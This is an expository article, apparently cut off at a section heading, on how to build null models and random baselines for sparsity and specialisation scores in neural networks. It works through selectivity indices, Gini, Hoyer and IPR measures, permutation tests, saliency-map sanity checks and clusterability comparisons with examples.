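# Null models and random baselines for measures of specialisation and sparsity in neural networks

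## What specialisation and sparsity scores measure

A specialisation score measures how selectively one part of a neural network responds to one kind of input. A sparsity score measures how far a list of numbers, such as a layer's activity on one input, consists of a few large values, with the rest at or near zero. People usually take high scores as a sign that training has given the network an orderly structure, but that interpretation depends on what the same formula would give for a network that had learned nothing.

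The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, is 0 when all units in a layer are equally active and close to 1 when one unit has all the activity. Suppose a single layer has many units with random weights, receives Gaussian inputs, and uses the most common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Gini coefficient of its activity is about 0.71, purely because of the shape of a Gaussian whose negative half has been set to zero. A reader who saw that value reported for a trained network could easily mistake it for learned sparsity.

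### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

Each hidden layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU. A *neuron* is one coordinate of a hidden layer after the nonlinearity. The layer's *width* is the number of its neurons, and *depth* is the number of layers a signal has passed through. For each input, a layer of width $n$ produces $n$ numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. A *direction* is a unit vector in that space, and the activity along it is the dot product of the vector with the point. Neurons are the directions along the coordinate axes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used the word in this broad sense, for a single unit or a linear combination of units.

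Nothing guarantees that the axes are the interesting directions. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, give the history briefly: work on language models found some neurons that respond mainly to one concept (monosemantic neurons) and others that respond to several distinct ones (polysemantic neurons), and later work argued that single-concept features need not line up with neurons at all. That later work looks for a *dictionary*, a set of directions, usually more than the layer has dimensions, from which one can rebuild the layer's activations as sparse sums. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns such a dictionary. From an activation vector $h$ it computes

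$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d .$$

Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and each column of $W_d$ is the dictionary direction for one latent. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most latents at zero.

Researchers compute these scores on both small algorithmic networks and large language models. A small algorithmic network has one or a few layers and learns a task with a short exact rule. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives $a$ and $b$ and returns the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a prime $p$. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) used a two-layer network with $p = 97$, for which the right answer to 60 and 50 is 13. Much of the interest in the task comes from grokking, the late jump from memorised training examples to correct answers on new ones. Researchers also know roughly what the trained network computes. *Probability-Signature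 Dynamics* (2026) describes how the input and output weights of many hidden units concentrate at matching Fourier frequencies, so that each of these units carries a wave of one frequency, and suitable combinations of waves give the answer. A large language model predicts text and has dozens of layers with thousands of neurons each. Researchers have no known solution against which to check its neurons, so their claims about those neurons depend far more on the score.

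### What can be sparse

Suppose we record the activity of a set of neurons on a set of inputs in a table, with a column for each neuron and a row for each input. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, built such a table from the responses of 674 cells in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain to 806 photographs of objects. A neuron has high *lifetime sparsity* if only a few entries in its column are large, and the response to an input has high *population sparsity* if only a few entries in that input's row are large.

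A population can be maximally sparse by one of these measures and not sparse at all by the other. If one neuron out of four fires equally on every input and the rest stay silent, population sparsity is maximal but the active neuron has no lifetime sparsity. If all four fire together on one input out of four and are otherwise silent, each neuron has maximal lifetime sparsity, but the population response to that input is completely dense. In real data, Lehky and colleagues measured both with kurtosis (defined below) and found a median of 1.88 for single neurons and 9.61 for the population. They traced the difference mainly to neurons having different dynamic ranges. As a warning, they describe a population in which 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second to every stimulus and one fires at 100. No neuron responds differently to different stimuli, yet the population's excess kurtosis, by direct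 calculation, is about 95.

The numbers in the list may also be weights. A network with few connections can have dense activity, and vice versa. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) treats the two kinds of sparsity as separate goals. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, Hoyer considered a method that rebuilds data from basis vectors and coefficients, and thought there was no general answer to which of the two should be sparse. He gave the example of a doctor who assumes that most diseases are rare but that each causes many symptoms. The list of diseases for each patient should then be sparse, but not the list of symptoms for each disease.

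Measuring specialisation, unlike sparsity, requires knowing what the inputs are, because specialisation is selectivity for something the experimenter can name, such as a class, a task, a cluster of inputs or a frequency. Suppose a neuron's responses to four inputs are 0, 0, 3 and 4. If the first two inputs are cats and the last two are dogs, the neuron is strongly selective for dogs. If the cats give 0 and 3 and the dogs give 0 and 4, it barely distinguishes them. Its lifetime sparsity is the same in both cases because the four responses are the same. Confusingly, Lehky and colleagues and others in neuroscience use "selectivity" to mean lifetime sparsity.

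### Scores of specialisation

For classes, the best-known score is the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which they adapted from neuroscience:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activity on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activity on all the others. If its responses are (0, 0) to the cats and (3, 4) to the dogs, the class means are 0 and 3.5 and the index is 1. If they are (0, 3) and (0, 4), the means are 1.5 and 2 and the index drops to 0.14. Multiplying the neuron's activity by a positive constant or reordering the inputs within a class doesn't change the index, but adding a constant to every response does.

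Implementations of the index differ slightly. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds $10^{-7}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron is dead, meaning that it never fires. The index also assumes that activity is never negative, so *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021), which scores selectivity for ranges of distance, takes absolute values. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different quantity, built from the labels of the images that excite a neuron most.

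A statistician would more naturally ask what share of the variance of a neuron's activity the class accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar r_c - \bar r)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the response to input $i$, $\bar r$ the overall mean, and $\bar r_c$ the mean over the $n_c$ inputs of class $c$. The dog neuron has $\eta^2 = 12.25/12.75 = 0.96$, and the mixed one $0.25/12.75 = 0.02$. This score survives rescaling and also the addition of a constant. Raise all four responses of the dog neuron by 10 and $\eta^2$ stays at 0.96, while the selectivity index falls from 1 to 0.15.

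Two reasonable scores can disagree about the same neuron, and in practice they do. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activity during training, lowered the class selectivity of feature maps in image networks but raised their mutual information with the class. They had noted that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity index. A high index does not necessarily mean that the network needs the neuron, either. When they silenced units one at a time, the rank correlation between selectivity and the resulting damage to performance was only 0.095 in a small digit-recognition network and −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

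For clusters, Abedsoltan and colleagues use one score for weights and another for activity. Their inputs fall into $K$ clusters. Each cluster $c$ has a mean $\mu_c$ and a predictive direction $v_c$, the direction along which the correct output varies inside that cluster. Let both have unit length and stand at right angles, and let $u_j$ be the neuron's weight vector divided by its own length. The specialisation score is then

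$$S_j = \max_c \left[(u_j\cdot\mu_c)^2 + (u_j\cdot v_c)^2\right]^{1/2},$$

the cosine of the angle between the weights and the nearest cluster's plane. Suppose there are two clusters and four input coordinates, with the means along coordinates 1 and 2 and the predictive directions along 3 and 4. Weights of (0, 0, 3, 4) have a cosine of 0.6 with the plane of cluster 1 and 0.8 with that of cluster 2, so $S = 0.8$, short of the 0.9 at which the paper counts a neuron as specialised. Reorder the weights to (0, 3, 0, 4) and they lie wholly in the plane of cluster 2, with $S = 1$. Rescaling the weights has no effect, and neither does rotating the weights together with the means and predictive directions. Rotating the weights alone changes $S$.

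The monosemanticity score is the share of a neuron's activation energy, meaning its mean squared activity, that comes from the cluster $c$ to which its weights are specialised:

$$M_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2 \mid c]}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[h_j^2 \mid r]} .$$

If the energies on four clusters are 0, 0, 9 and 16 and the weights point to the fourth cluster, $M = 16/25 = 0.64$. If they point to the third, $M = 0.36$, although the activity is identical. Rescaling the neuron's activity or shuffling inputs within a cluster leaves $M$ unchanged, but moving inputs between clusters changes it. A neuron can therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M$, which is why the paper distinguishes "specialised" from "monosemantic".

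### Scores of sparsity

The remaining scores can be computed for any list of magnitudes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as a column or row of the table, or a set of weights. The examples below use the list (0, 0, 3, 4), whose sum is 7 and whose sum of squares is 25.

The **Gini coefficient** sorts the entries from smallest to largest and computes

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{x_{(k)}}{\sum_i x_i}\cdot\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n},$$

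which gives 0.54. Its ceiling is $1 - 1/n$, so four numbers can never score above 0.75.

The **Hoyer measure** compares the sum of the entries with their Euclidean length:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt n - \sum_i x_i / \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt n - 1} .$$

In the example, the measure is $(2 - 7/5)/(2-1) = 0.6$. It is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. *DeepHoyer* (2019) turned it into a training penalty to make networks sparser. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) acknowledges that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity, but uses it because rescaling does not affect it.

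The **Treves–Rolls** measure comes from neurophysiology, and it exists in versions that run in opposite directions. The original is an activity fraction,

$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i/n\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2/n},$$

and low values mean sparse. *Creative destruction*, a simulation study of activity on the mammalian brain's wiring, gives its range as $1/n$ for one active unit up to 1 for uniform activity. The example has $a = 0.49$. Lehky and colleagues use the reversed form $(1-a)/(1-1/n)$, which gives 0.68 for the same list, and *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies that form to the units of an artificial network, both over stimuli and over units. "Treves–Rolls" without further comment means $a$ from here on. Since $a$ is just $(\sum x_i)^2/\sum x_i^2$ divided by $n$, it ranks lists of the same length exactly as the Hoyer measure does.

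The **inverse participation ratio** (IPR) is

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2},$$

or $337/625 = 0.54$ here. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives the general family, of which fourth powers are one case. The IPR runs from $1/n$ to 1, and its reciprocal is roughly the number of entries that matter. It came into the study of small algorithmic networks through Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), where the list is a neuron's weights after a Fourier transform. In that use it becomes a specialisation score, for frequency. Consider the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). All four have the same size, so the IPR is 0.25, the lowest possible. As a wave, however, they consist of a single frequency, and the IPR of their Fourier coefficients is 1. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) computed it for every neuron and reported means of 0.43 for networks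 that grokked and 0.53 for networks that learned steadily.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) uses a simpler score for the same purpose, dividing the largest Fourier component of a neuron's input weights by the average component, leaving out the constant one. Silencing the neurons that this score classified as unstructured changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average over 15 training runs. Frequency specialisation in these networks is therefore tied to function, while Morcos and colleagues' ablations suggest that class selectivity is not.

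**Excess kurtosis** subtracts the mean first:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2} - 3 .$$

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis gives a Gaussian a score of zero. Rare large values raise the score, but no value can be very rare in a short list. The example scores −1.85, and even (0, 0, 0, 1), the sparsest possible list of four values, scores −0.67. Lehky and colleagues point out a milder form of this problem in recordings, where small samples miss the rare strong responses and so underestimate selectivity and sparseness.

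**L0** is the number of non-zero entries, 2 in the example, and a low value means sparse. For an SAE, it is the number of latents active on an input. L0 is unusable on noisy data because an entry of 0.0001 counts as much as an entry of 100, though ReLU avoids most of this problem by producing exact zeros. Some SAEs keep only the k largest latents, where k is chosen in advance, so L0 is at most k.

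### Which changes leave a score unaltered

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, proposed six properties that a sparsity measure should have, most of them taken from the economics of inequality:

- *Robin Hood*: moving some of a large entry to a smaller one, without swapping their ranks, lowers sparsity.
- *Scaling*: multiplying everything by a positive constant changes nothing.
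- *Rising Tide*: adding a constant to every entry lowers sparsity.
- *Cloning*: joining the list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- *Bill Gates*: making one entry ever larger raises sparsity.
- *Babies*: appending a zero raises sparsity.

Of the fifteen measures they tested, only the Gini coefficient has all six properties. Hoyer lacks only Cloning. The IPR, which they list as $\kappa_4$ and call kurtosis although it does not subtract the mean, lacks Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies. Its Robin Hood failure is small. Changing (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) makes the list more even, but the IPR rises from 0.656 to 0.659. They also observed that the IPR hardly changes as zeros replace ones in a list, until the list is already quite sparse. The activity fraction $a$, which was not among the fifteen, equals $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. One can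 check from this formula that $a$ has all six properties once low values count as sparse.

Arithmetic on the example shows the differences:

| Score | (0, 0, 3, 4) | 1 added to each | List cloned | Zero appended | Rotated to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Hoyer | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Treves–Rolls $a$ | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 1 |
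| IPR | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Excess kurtosis | −1.85 | −1.85 | −1.85 | −1.62 | undefined |
| L0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Hurley and Rickard call Cloning somewhat controversial, and *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* dismisses it as not crucial. That seems right for lists of one fixed length. But Cloning matters a great deal for comparing a narrow layer with a wide one, because duplicating every neuron makes a layer no sparser in any useful sense and halves its IPR.

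All six scores stay the same if the entries are reordered or all multiplied by the same positive number. Scaling each neuron by a different factor can change a population score. In the data of Lehky and colleagues, dividing each neuron's activity by its own mean lowered the population kurtosis from 9.61 to 7.98. The single-neuron kurtosis stayed at 1.88, because all of a neuron's responses were divided by the same number. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output. Doing this to the fourth neuron in the example changes the activity to (0, 0, 3, 40) and raises the IPR from 0.54 to 0.99.

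Rotation changes all of these scores. It preserves a vector's length, which is 5 in the example, but little else, so one rotation takes (0, 0, 3, 4) to (5, 0, 0, 0) and another takes it to four equal entries. Class selectivity and the variance explained by class, when computed for each neuron, also change if rotated directions replace the neuron axes. The exception is the ratio of between-class variance to total variance when each is summed over all the neurons in a layer. This ratio is the same in every rotated set of axes, so it cannot show whether neurons are special.

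No formula determines how large a value must be before a network counts as sparse. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, complained that people confuse whether one network is sparser than another with whether a network is sparse. They trained a model of visual cortex twice on the same natural images, changing only the initial firing thresholds and the initial strength of inhibition between neurons. Lifetime and population sparsity fell during training in one run and rose in the other, and the two models ended at very similar levels.

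## What a null model keeps and what it randomises

A test of a score starts with a *null hypothesis* that the property under test, such as a neuron's preference for dogs, is absent. A *null model* is a version of the system with that property randomised and other stated properties kept. Scoring many random draws from it gives a *null distribution*, whose mean is the *baseline value*. The *effect size* is the distance between the real score and the baseline value, in the score's own units or in standard deviations of the null distribution. The *p-value* is the probability of scoring at least as high as the real system if the null hypothesis is true.

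### A worked test

The neuron in the earlier example responds 0 and 0 to two cats and 3 and 4 to two dogs, which gives it a class selectivity index of 1. To test whether it prefers dogs, we can permute the labels and leave the responses unchanged. The four inputs can be split into two pairs in three ways. One split gives an index of 1 and the other two give 0.14, so the baseline is their mean, 0.43. The p-value is 1/3, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that the neuron prefers dogs.

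Doubling the data gives four cats at 0 and four dogs at 3, 4, 3 and 4. There are 70 ways to choose which four inputs get the label "cat", and two of them give an index of 1. The baseline value falls to 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the effect size is 0.72, or 2.7 standard deviations. The p-value is 2/70, about 0.03, although the index is still 1.

With hundreds of inputs nobody can list every relabelling. One draws $B$ of them at random instead and computes the Monte Carlo p-value

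$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $T_b$ the score of draw $b$. If 3 out of 99 shuffles reach an index of 1, then $\hat p = 4/100 = 0.04$. The added 1 stands for the real labelling. Under the null hypothesis the real score is just one more draw, equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$, so $\hat p$ comes out at 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, however small $B$ is. The number of draws sets only the resolution: the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. For scores such as L0, where low values mean sparse, one counts the draws at least as low as the real score. Anyone who tests thousands of neurons at once also needs a stricter threshold, since about one in twenty neurons with no preference can fall below 0.05 by chance.

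### What to destroy and what to keep

A null model should destroy the claimed property and keep everything else that could produce the score. If some of the property survives in the null model, the test fails to detect it. If the null model also destroys other features that affect the score, those features may be the cause of a low p-value. Shuffling the labels in the example leaves the neuron silent on half of its inputs, which contributes to the baseline value of 0.28. A null model that also evened out the responses would have a lower baseline value, and the neuron's sparsity would be mistaken for selectivity.

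The quantity to keep is sometimes less obvious. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) split the information that two variables carry about a third into redundant information (available from either variable), unique information (available from only one) and synergistic information (available only from both together). When they raised only the noise in a simulated system, it went from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. Dividing each part by the total did not remove this change, because the parts don't grow in proportion to the total. Most random systems with a total of 1 nat (a unit of information) are dominated by unique information, while most with 3 nats are dominated by synergy. Their null model keeps the total and randomises the rest, and they report each part as its quantile in the null distribution. For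 a system that they had built to be redundant, the quantile of the redundant information stayed close to 1 as the noise parameter rose from 1 to 100.

Four controls cover most claims about specialisation and sparsity. Untrained networks and shuffled labels each come in two versions. A control refutes the claim in its row if the null model scores about as high as the real network.

| Control | What one randomises | What stays the same | Claim it can refute |
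|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | All weights, set as at initialisation | Architecture, inputs | Training produced the score |
| Untrained network, re-randomised version | The individual values of the trained weights | Architecture, inputs, mean and variance of each weight matrix | The score depends on how training arranged the weights, beyond their overall scale |
| Shuffled labels, at evaluation | Which label goes with which input during scoring | The network, all its activity, class sizes | The neuron responds to the class |
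| Shuffled labels, in training | The labels from which a new network learns | Architecture, inputs, training procedure | The score comes from learning the real relation between inputs and labels |
| Random directions | The axes along which one measures activity | The network, and all distances and angles between its activation vectors | Neurons are special directions |
| Random dictionary | The dictionary's directions | The network, its activity, the number of directions and, if one fixes it, L0 | The learned dictionary found structure that arbitrary directions miss |

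No control can test a score that it leaves unchanged. Random rotation, for example, cannot test the layer-wide ratio of between-class to total variance. If the mean activity of two neurons is (0, 0) for cats and (4, 0) for dogs, a rotation by 45 degrees moves the mean for dogs to (2.83, 2.83), and its squared distance from the mean for cats is still 16. All $B$ draws therefore equal the real score, and $\hat p = (1+B)/(B+1) = 1$ for a trained network, an untrained one or a table of random numbers. This does not show that neurons are no better than random directions, because the test could not have given any other result. On a computer, rounding errors can also break the ties and produce almost any p-value. Shuffling labels at evaluation also cannot test lifetime sparsity, because the formula contains no labels.

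### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did much to bring these controls to explanations of neural networks. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. People tended to judge these maps by eye, although an edge detector, which involves no training, produces similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output, and that one should reject a method whose invariances conflict with its purpose.

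"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The parameter randomisation test replaces trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The data randomisation test permutes the training labels and trains a new network on them. Each new network fitted more than 95% of the false labels, which it could do only by memorising them. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. For two other methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high. The correlation between signed values fell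 to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result of a sanity check also depends on the images. It built tasks in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. On these tasks guided backpropagation passed, because its maps for the trained network were clearly different from those for a random network. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore pass on another.

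Passing the test is also weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the layer-by-layer test, and took the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that its maps show what the model sees. But a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also produce a new map for new weights. The test can show that a map ignores the weights, but not that a map which depends on them is correct. The same is true for a specialisation score.

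### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns these checks into a general argument about research on the insides of AI systems. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The argument has four premises:

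1. Current methods return plausible explanations even for networks that contain no relevant mechanism.
2. An explanation is an estimate, which a researcher fits to a finite record of a network's activity.
3. Estimates need a statement of uncertainty and a test against explicit alternatives, which are cheap to build for a neural network.
4. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same record equally well.

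It concludes that researchers should report null models, uncertainty and the scope of each claim.

The evidence for false positives is strong. One experiment tested the language model BERT with *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a layer's activity. Using 1,000 sentences, the probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative far better than random guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from its random counterparts. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers did better than the random networks.

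The other layers may still contain grammatical information. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains, the vectors that represent individual words already carry much of it, and it survives a pass through random layers. The null model undermines the claim that training those layers added it. A third experiment, on the language model Pythia-160m, kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later blocks. A linear probe for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variance at the word vectors and about 38% after the random blocks. The trained model did only slightly better, but in its last layers it was about 25 standard deviations above the null distribution, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance.

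The claim that explanations are estimates has a formal version. One chooses a distribution $\mu$ over questions $q$ about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and an error measure $D$. The best explanation $e$ is the one that minimises

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. For a probe, the explanations are linear classifiers and the error is the rate of misclassification or a similar loss.

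Some scores may not fit this description. The class selectivity of a neuron on a fixed set of inputs can be calculated directly, with no unknown quantity to estimate. The paper discusses the position of Bordt and colleagues, who regard explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. It replies that this works for questions about observed activity, but that many claims concern what a component does, which only an intervention can settle. The reply is fair, but null tests do not require the whole framework. Adebayo and colleagues ran theirs without it, and a p-value can simply show where a descriptive statistic falls among the values that random systems give. Estimation matters when someone generalises from the scored inputs to untested ones.

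A null test cannot distinguish between incompatible explanations that score equally well. Suppose a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Node $A$ alone, node $B$ alone, and both together each reproduce the output perfectly. These three explanations have the same score, so they beat any null model by the same margin. Separating them requires intervening on the network, for instance by setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the explanation with $B$ alone predicts 0.

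The paper also answers critics who want better methods rather than more statistics, pointing out that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and probes of limited capacity, are statistical remedies introduced case by case. Other critics judge explanations by their usefulness, and it replies that a benchmark without a null model can also reward dead-salmon artefacts. These answers seem sound, but the paper goes too far in claiming that no such artefacts can remain once the null model reinitialises all the weights. A random network can still pass up to 5% of the time at the 0.05 level. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, which is reasonable as long as nobody later reports those hypotheses as findings.

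### When two null models disagree

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They used an algorithm to form 12 groups and computed the *n-cut*, which is the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group, summed over all groups. A low n-cut means the network is clusterable. They compared trained networks with untrained ones and with 50 copies in which they had shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the same set of weights in each layer but randomises their positions.

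The table gives mean n-cuts for a fully connected network with four hidden layers of width 256, a small convolutional network and a larger convolutional network of the VGG type. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Dropout turns off random neurons during training, pruning removes 90% of the weights, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero.

| Network and training | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled weights | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
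|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, no extras | 10.02 | 10.2–10.4 | 10.17 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 10.2–10.4 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, L1 penalty | 9.06 | 10.2–10.4 | 6.50 ± 0.14 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruning | 10.46 | 10.90–10.95 | 10.03 ± 0.04 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 8.45–8.63 | 7.98 ± 0.21 | 5 of 5 |
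| VGG, CIFAR-10, L1 penalty | 5.29 | 8.45–8.63 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 0 of 5 |

With an L1 penalty, the fully connected network is clearly more clusterable than an untrained one but clearly less clusterable than its own shuffles. Training lowered the n-cut by making the weights uneven in size, but a random arrangement of the same weights would have lowered it further. The comparison with shuffles therefore refutes the claim that training sorts this network's neurons into groups, which the comparison with untrained networks would have seemed to confirm.

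Comparison with untrained networks can also mislead. Filan and colleagues trained the fully connected network on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, and it never got above chance. Its n-cut stayed near 10.3 until pruning, which lowered it to 9.34. Compared with untrained networks, it would count as clusterable even though it had learned nothing. Comparison with shuffles avoided this error, since their mean n-cut was 9.33 and none of the ten runs had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. With only 3,000 random images and no dropout, the network could memorise the labels. Its n-cut after pruning was then 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, and all ten runs had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles. Fitting the data was therefore enough to arrange the weights in groups, even though there was no rule to learn.

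Pruned networks were also more clusterable than shuffles that moved only the non-zero weights and so kept the pattern of connections. These shuffles were more clusterable than the full shuffles, so part of the effect came from which connections had survived pruning. The results with an L2 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the squared weights, are harder to trust. Some of those networks had n-cuts near zero because small groups had separated from the rest, and the researchers retrained until the value was well above zero. They do not describe filtering the shuffles in the same way, although null draws should go through the same selection as the real system.

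The comparison with six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, shows why a p-value should be reported with an effect size. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 both fall below all 100 of their shuffles, so both have a p-value of 0.01, the smallest possible with 100 shuffles. ResNet-18 is 7% below its baseline value, or about two standard deviations. ResNet-50 is only 1.4% below, but this is dozens of standard deviations because its shuffles vary so little.

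A one-sided p-value can also hide a strong result in the opposite direction. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each network with 320 shuffles. Of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles, while five were less clusterable than all of theirs. A low n-cut doesn't show that the groups have a function. To test that, Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, used another null model, random groups of the same size from the same layer. Many, but not all, of the groups that clustering found mattered more to performance, or responded more consistently to features of the input, than random groups did.

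A study based on a fly's brain gives an even clearer reversal. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) simulated foraging agents whose brains were a compressed version of the fly's connectome, the map of its neural wiring. These agents evolved for 600 generations alongside agents whose wiring was randomised by one of two standard null models. One shuffles where each neuron group's connections go, and the other swaps connections while preserving how many each group sends and receives. In a late evaluation, the agents with the fly's wiring scored 0.22 units of fitness below those with shuffled connections and 0.20 below those with swapped connections.

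The standard null models changed more of the wiring than Park intended. They sent about 10.6% of the output from smell receptors directly to groups that control movement, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring. Park then built null models that keep every connection leaving a sensory group or entering a movement group and randomise only the interior. The differences from these models were +0.002 and −0.074, within the ±0.10 that Park counted as equivalent. The second result is marginal because it would fail a bound of 0.075, and Park chose the ±0.10 bound after seeing the first experiment. On the primary measure, fitness averaged over the whole run, Park detected no difference from any of the null models.

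Park also tested directly whether the shortcut from smell to movement was responsible. Adding this shortcut to the real wiring raised fitness by 0.44, with a gain in all ten repetitions. Later, Park rewired the same boundary connections the same number of times without creating shortcuts, and fitness changed by only 0.007.

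## Untrained and re-randomised networks

Filan and Park shuffled the connections of a trained network. A more common control is the same architecture with random weights. Different ways of drawing those weights can give different baseline values.

### Building the control

The simplest version uses the network as it was before training. Anyone with the initialisation code can generate as many untrained copies as they like. The developers of Pythia, a family of language models for research, also published each model's exact starting weights as "step 0".

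A re-randomised network replaces each trained weight matrix with one of the same shape, filled with independent Gaussian draws that have the mean and variance of the trained entries. On average this preserves the sum of squared weights. For example, the weights 0, 0, 3 and 4 have mean 1.75 and variance 3.1875, so four new draws have an expected sum of squares of $4(1.75^2 + 3.1875) = 25$, the same as before. But a Gaussian draw is practically never exactly zero, so the method also destroys any sparsity in the weights themselves, such as the two zeros here.

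Permuting the entries, as Filan and colleagues did, preserves the number of zeros. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) made their random network this way, by permuting the trained weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-classification network from 2012.

In a language model, an embedding matrix gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a vector. One can randomise this matrix too, or keep it as trained and randomise only the layers that follow. The second option preserves whatever training put into the vectors, such as similar vectors for related words, so any drop in the score must come from randomising the later layers.

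The last version keeps the trained weights and replaces the inputs with noise. Each occurrence of a token gets a new Gaussian vector, even if the same token has appeared before, so the network's activity cannot depend on which word was there.

| Version | Token vectors | Later layers | Same vector each time a token occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Original initialisation (step 0) | As initialised | As initialised | Yes |
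| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, trained mean and variance | Random, trained mean and variance | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, trained mean and variance | Yes |
| Fresh noise | New Gaussian draw at every occurrence | Trained | No |

### Why weight scale matters

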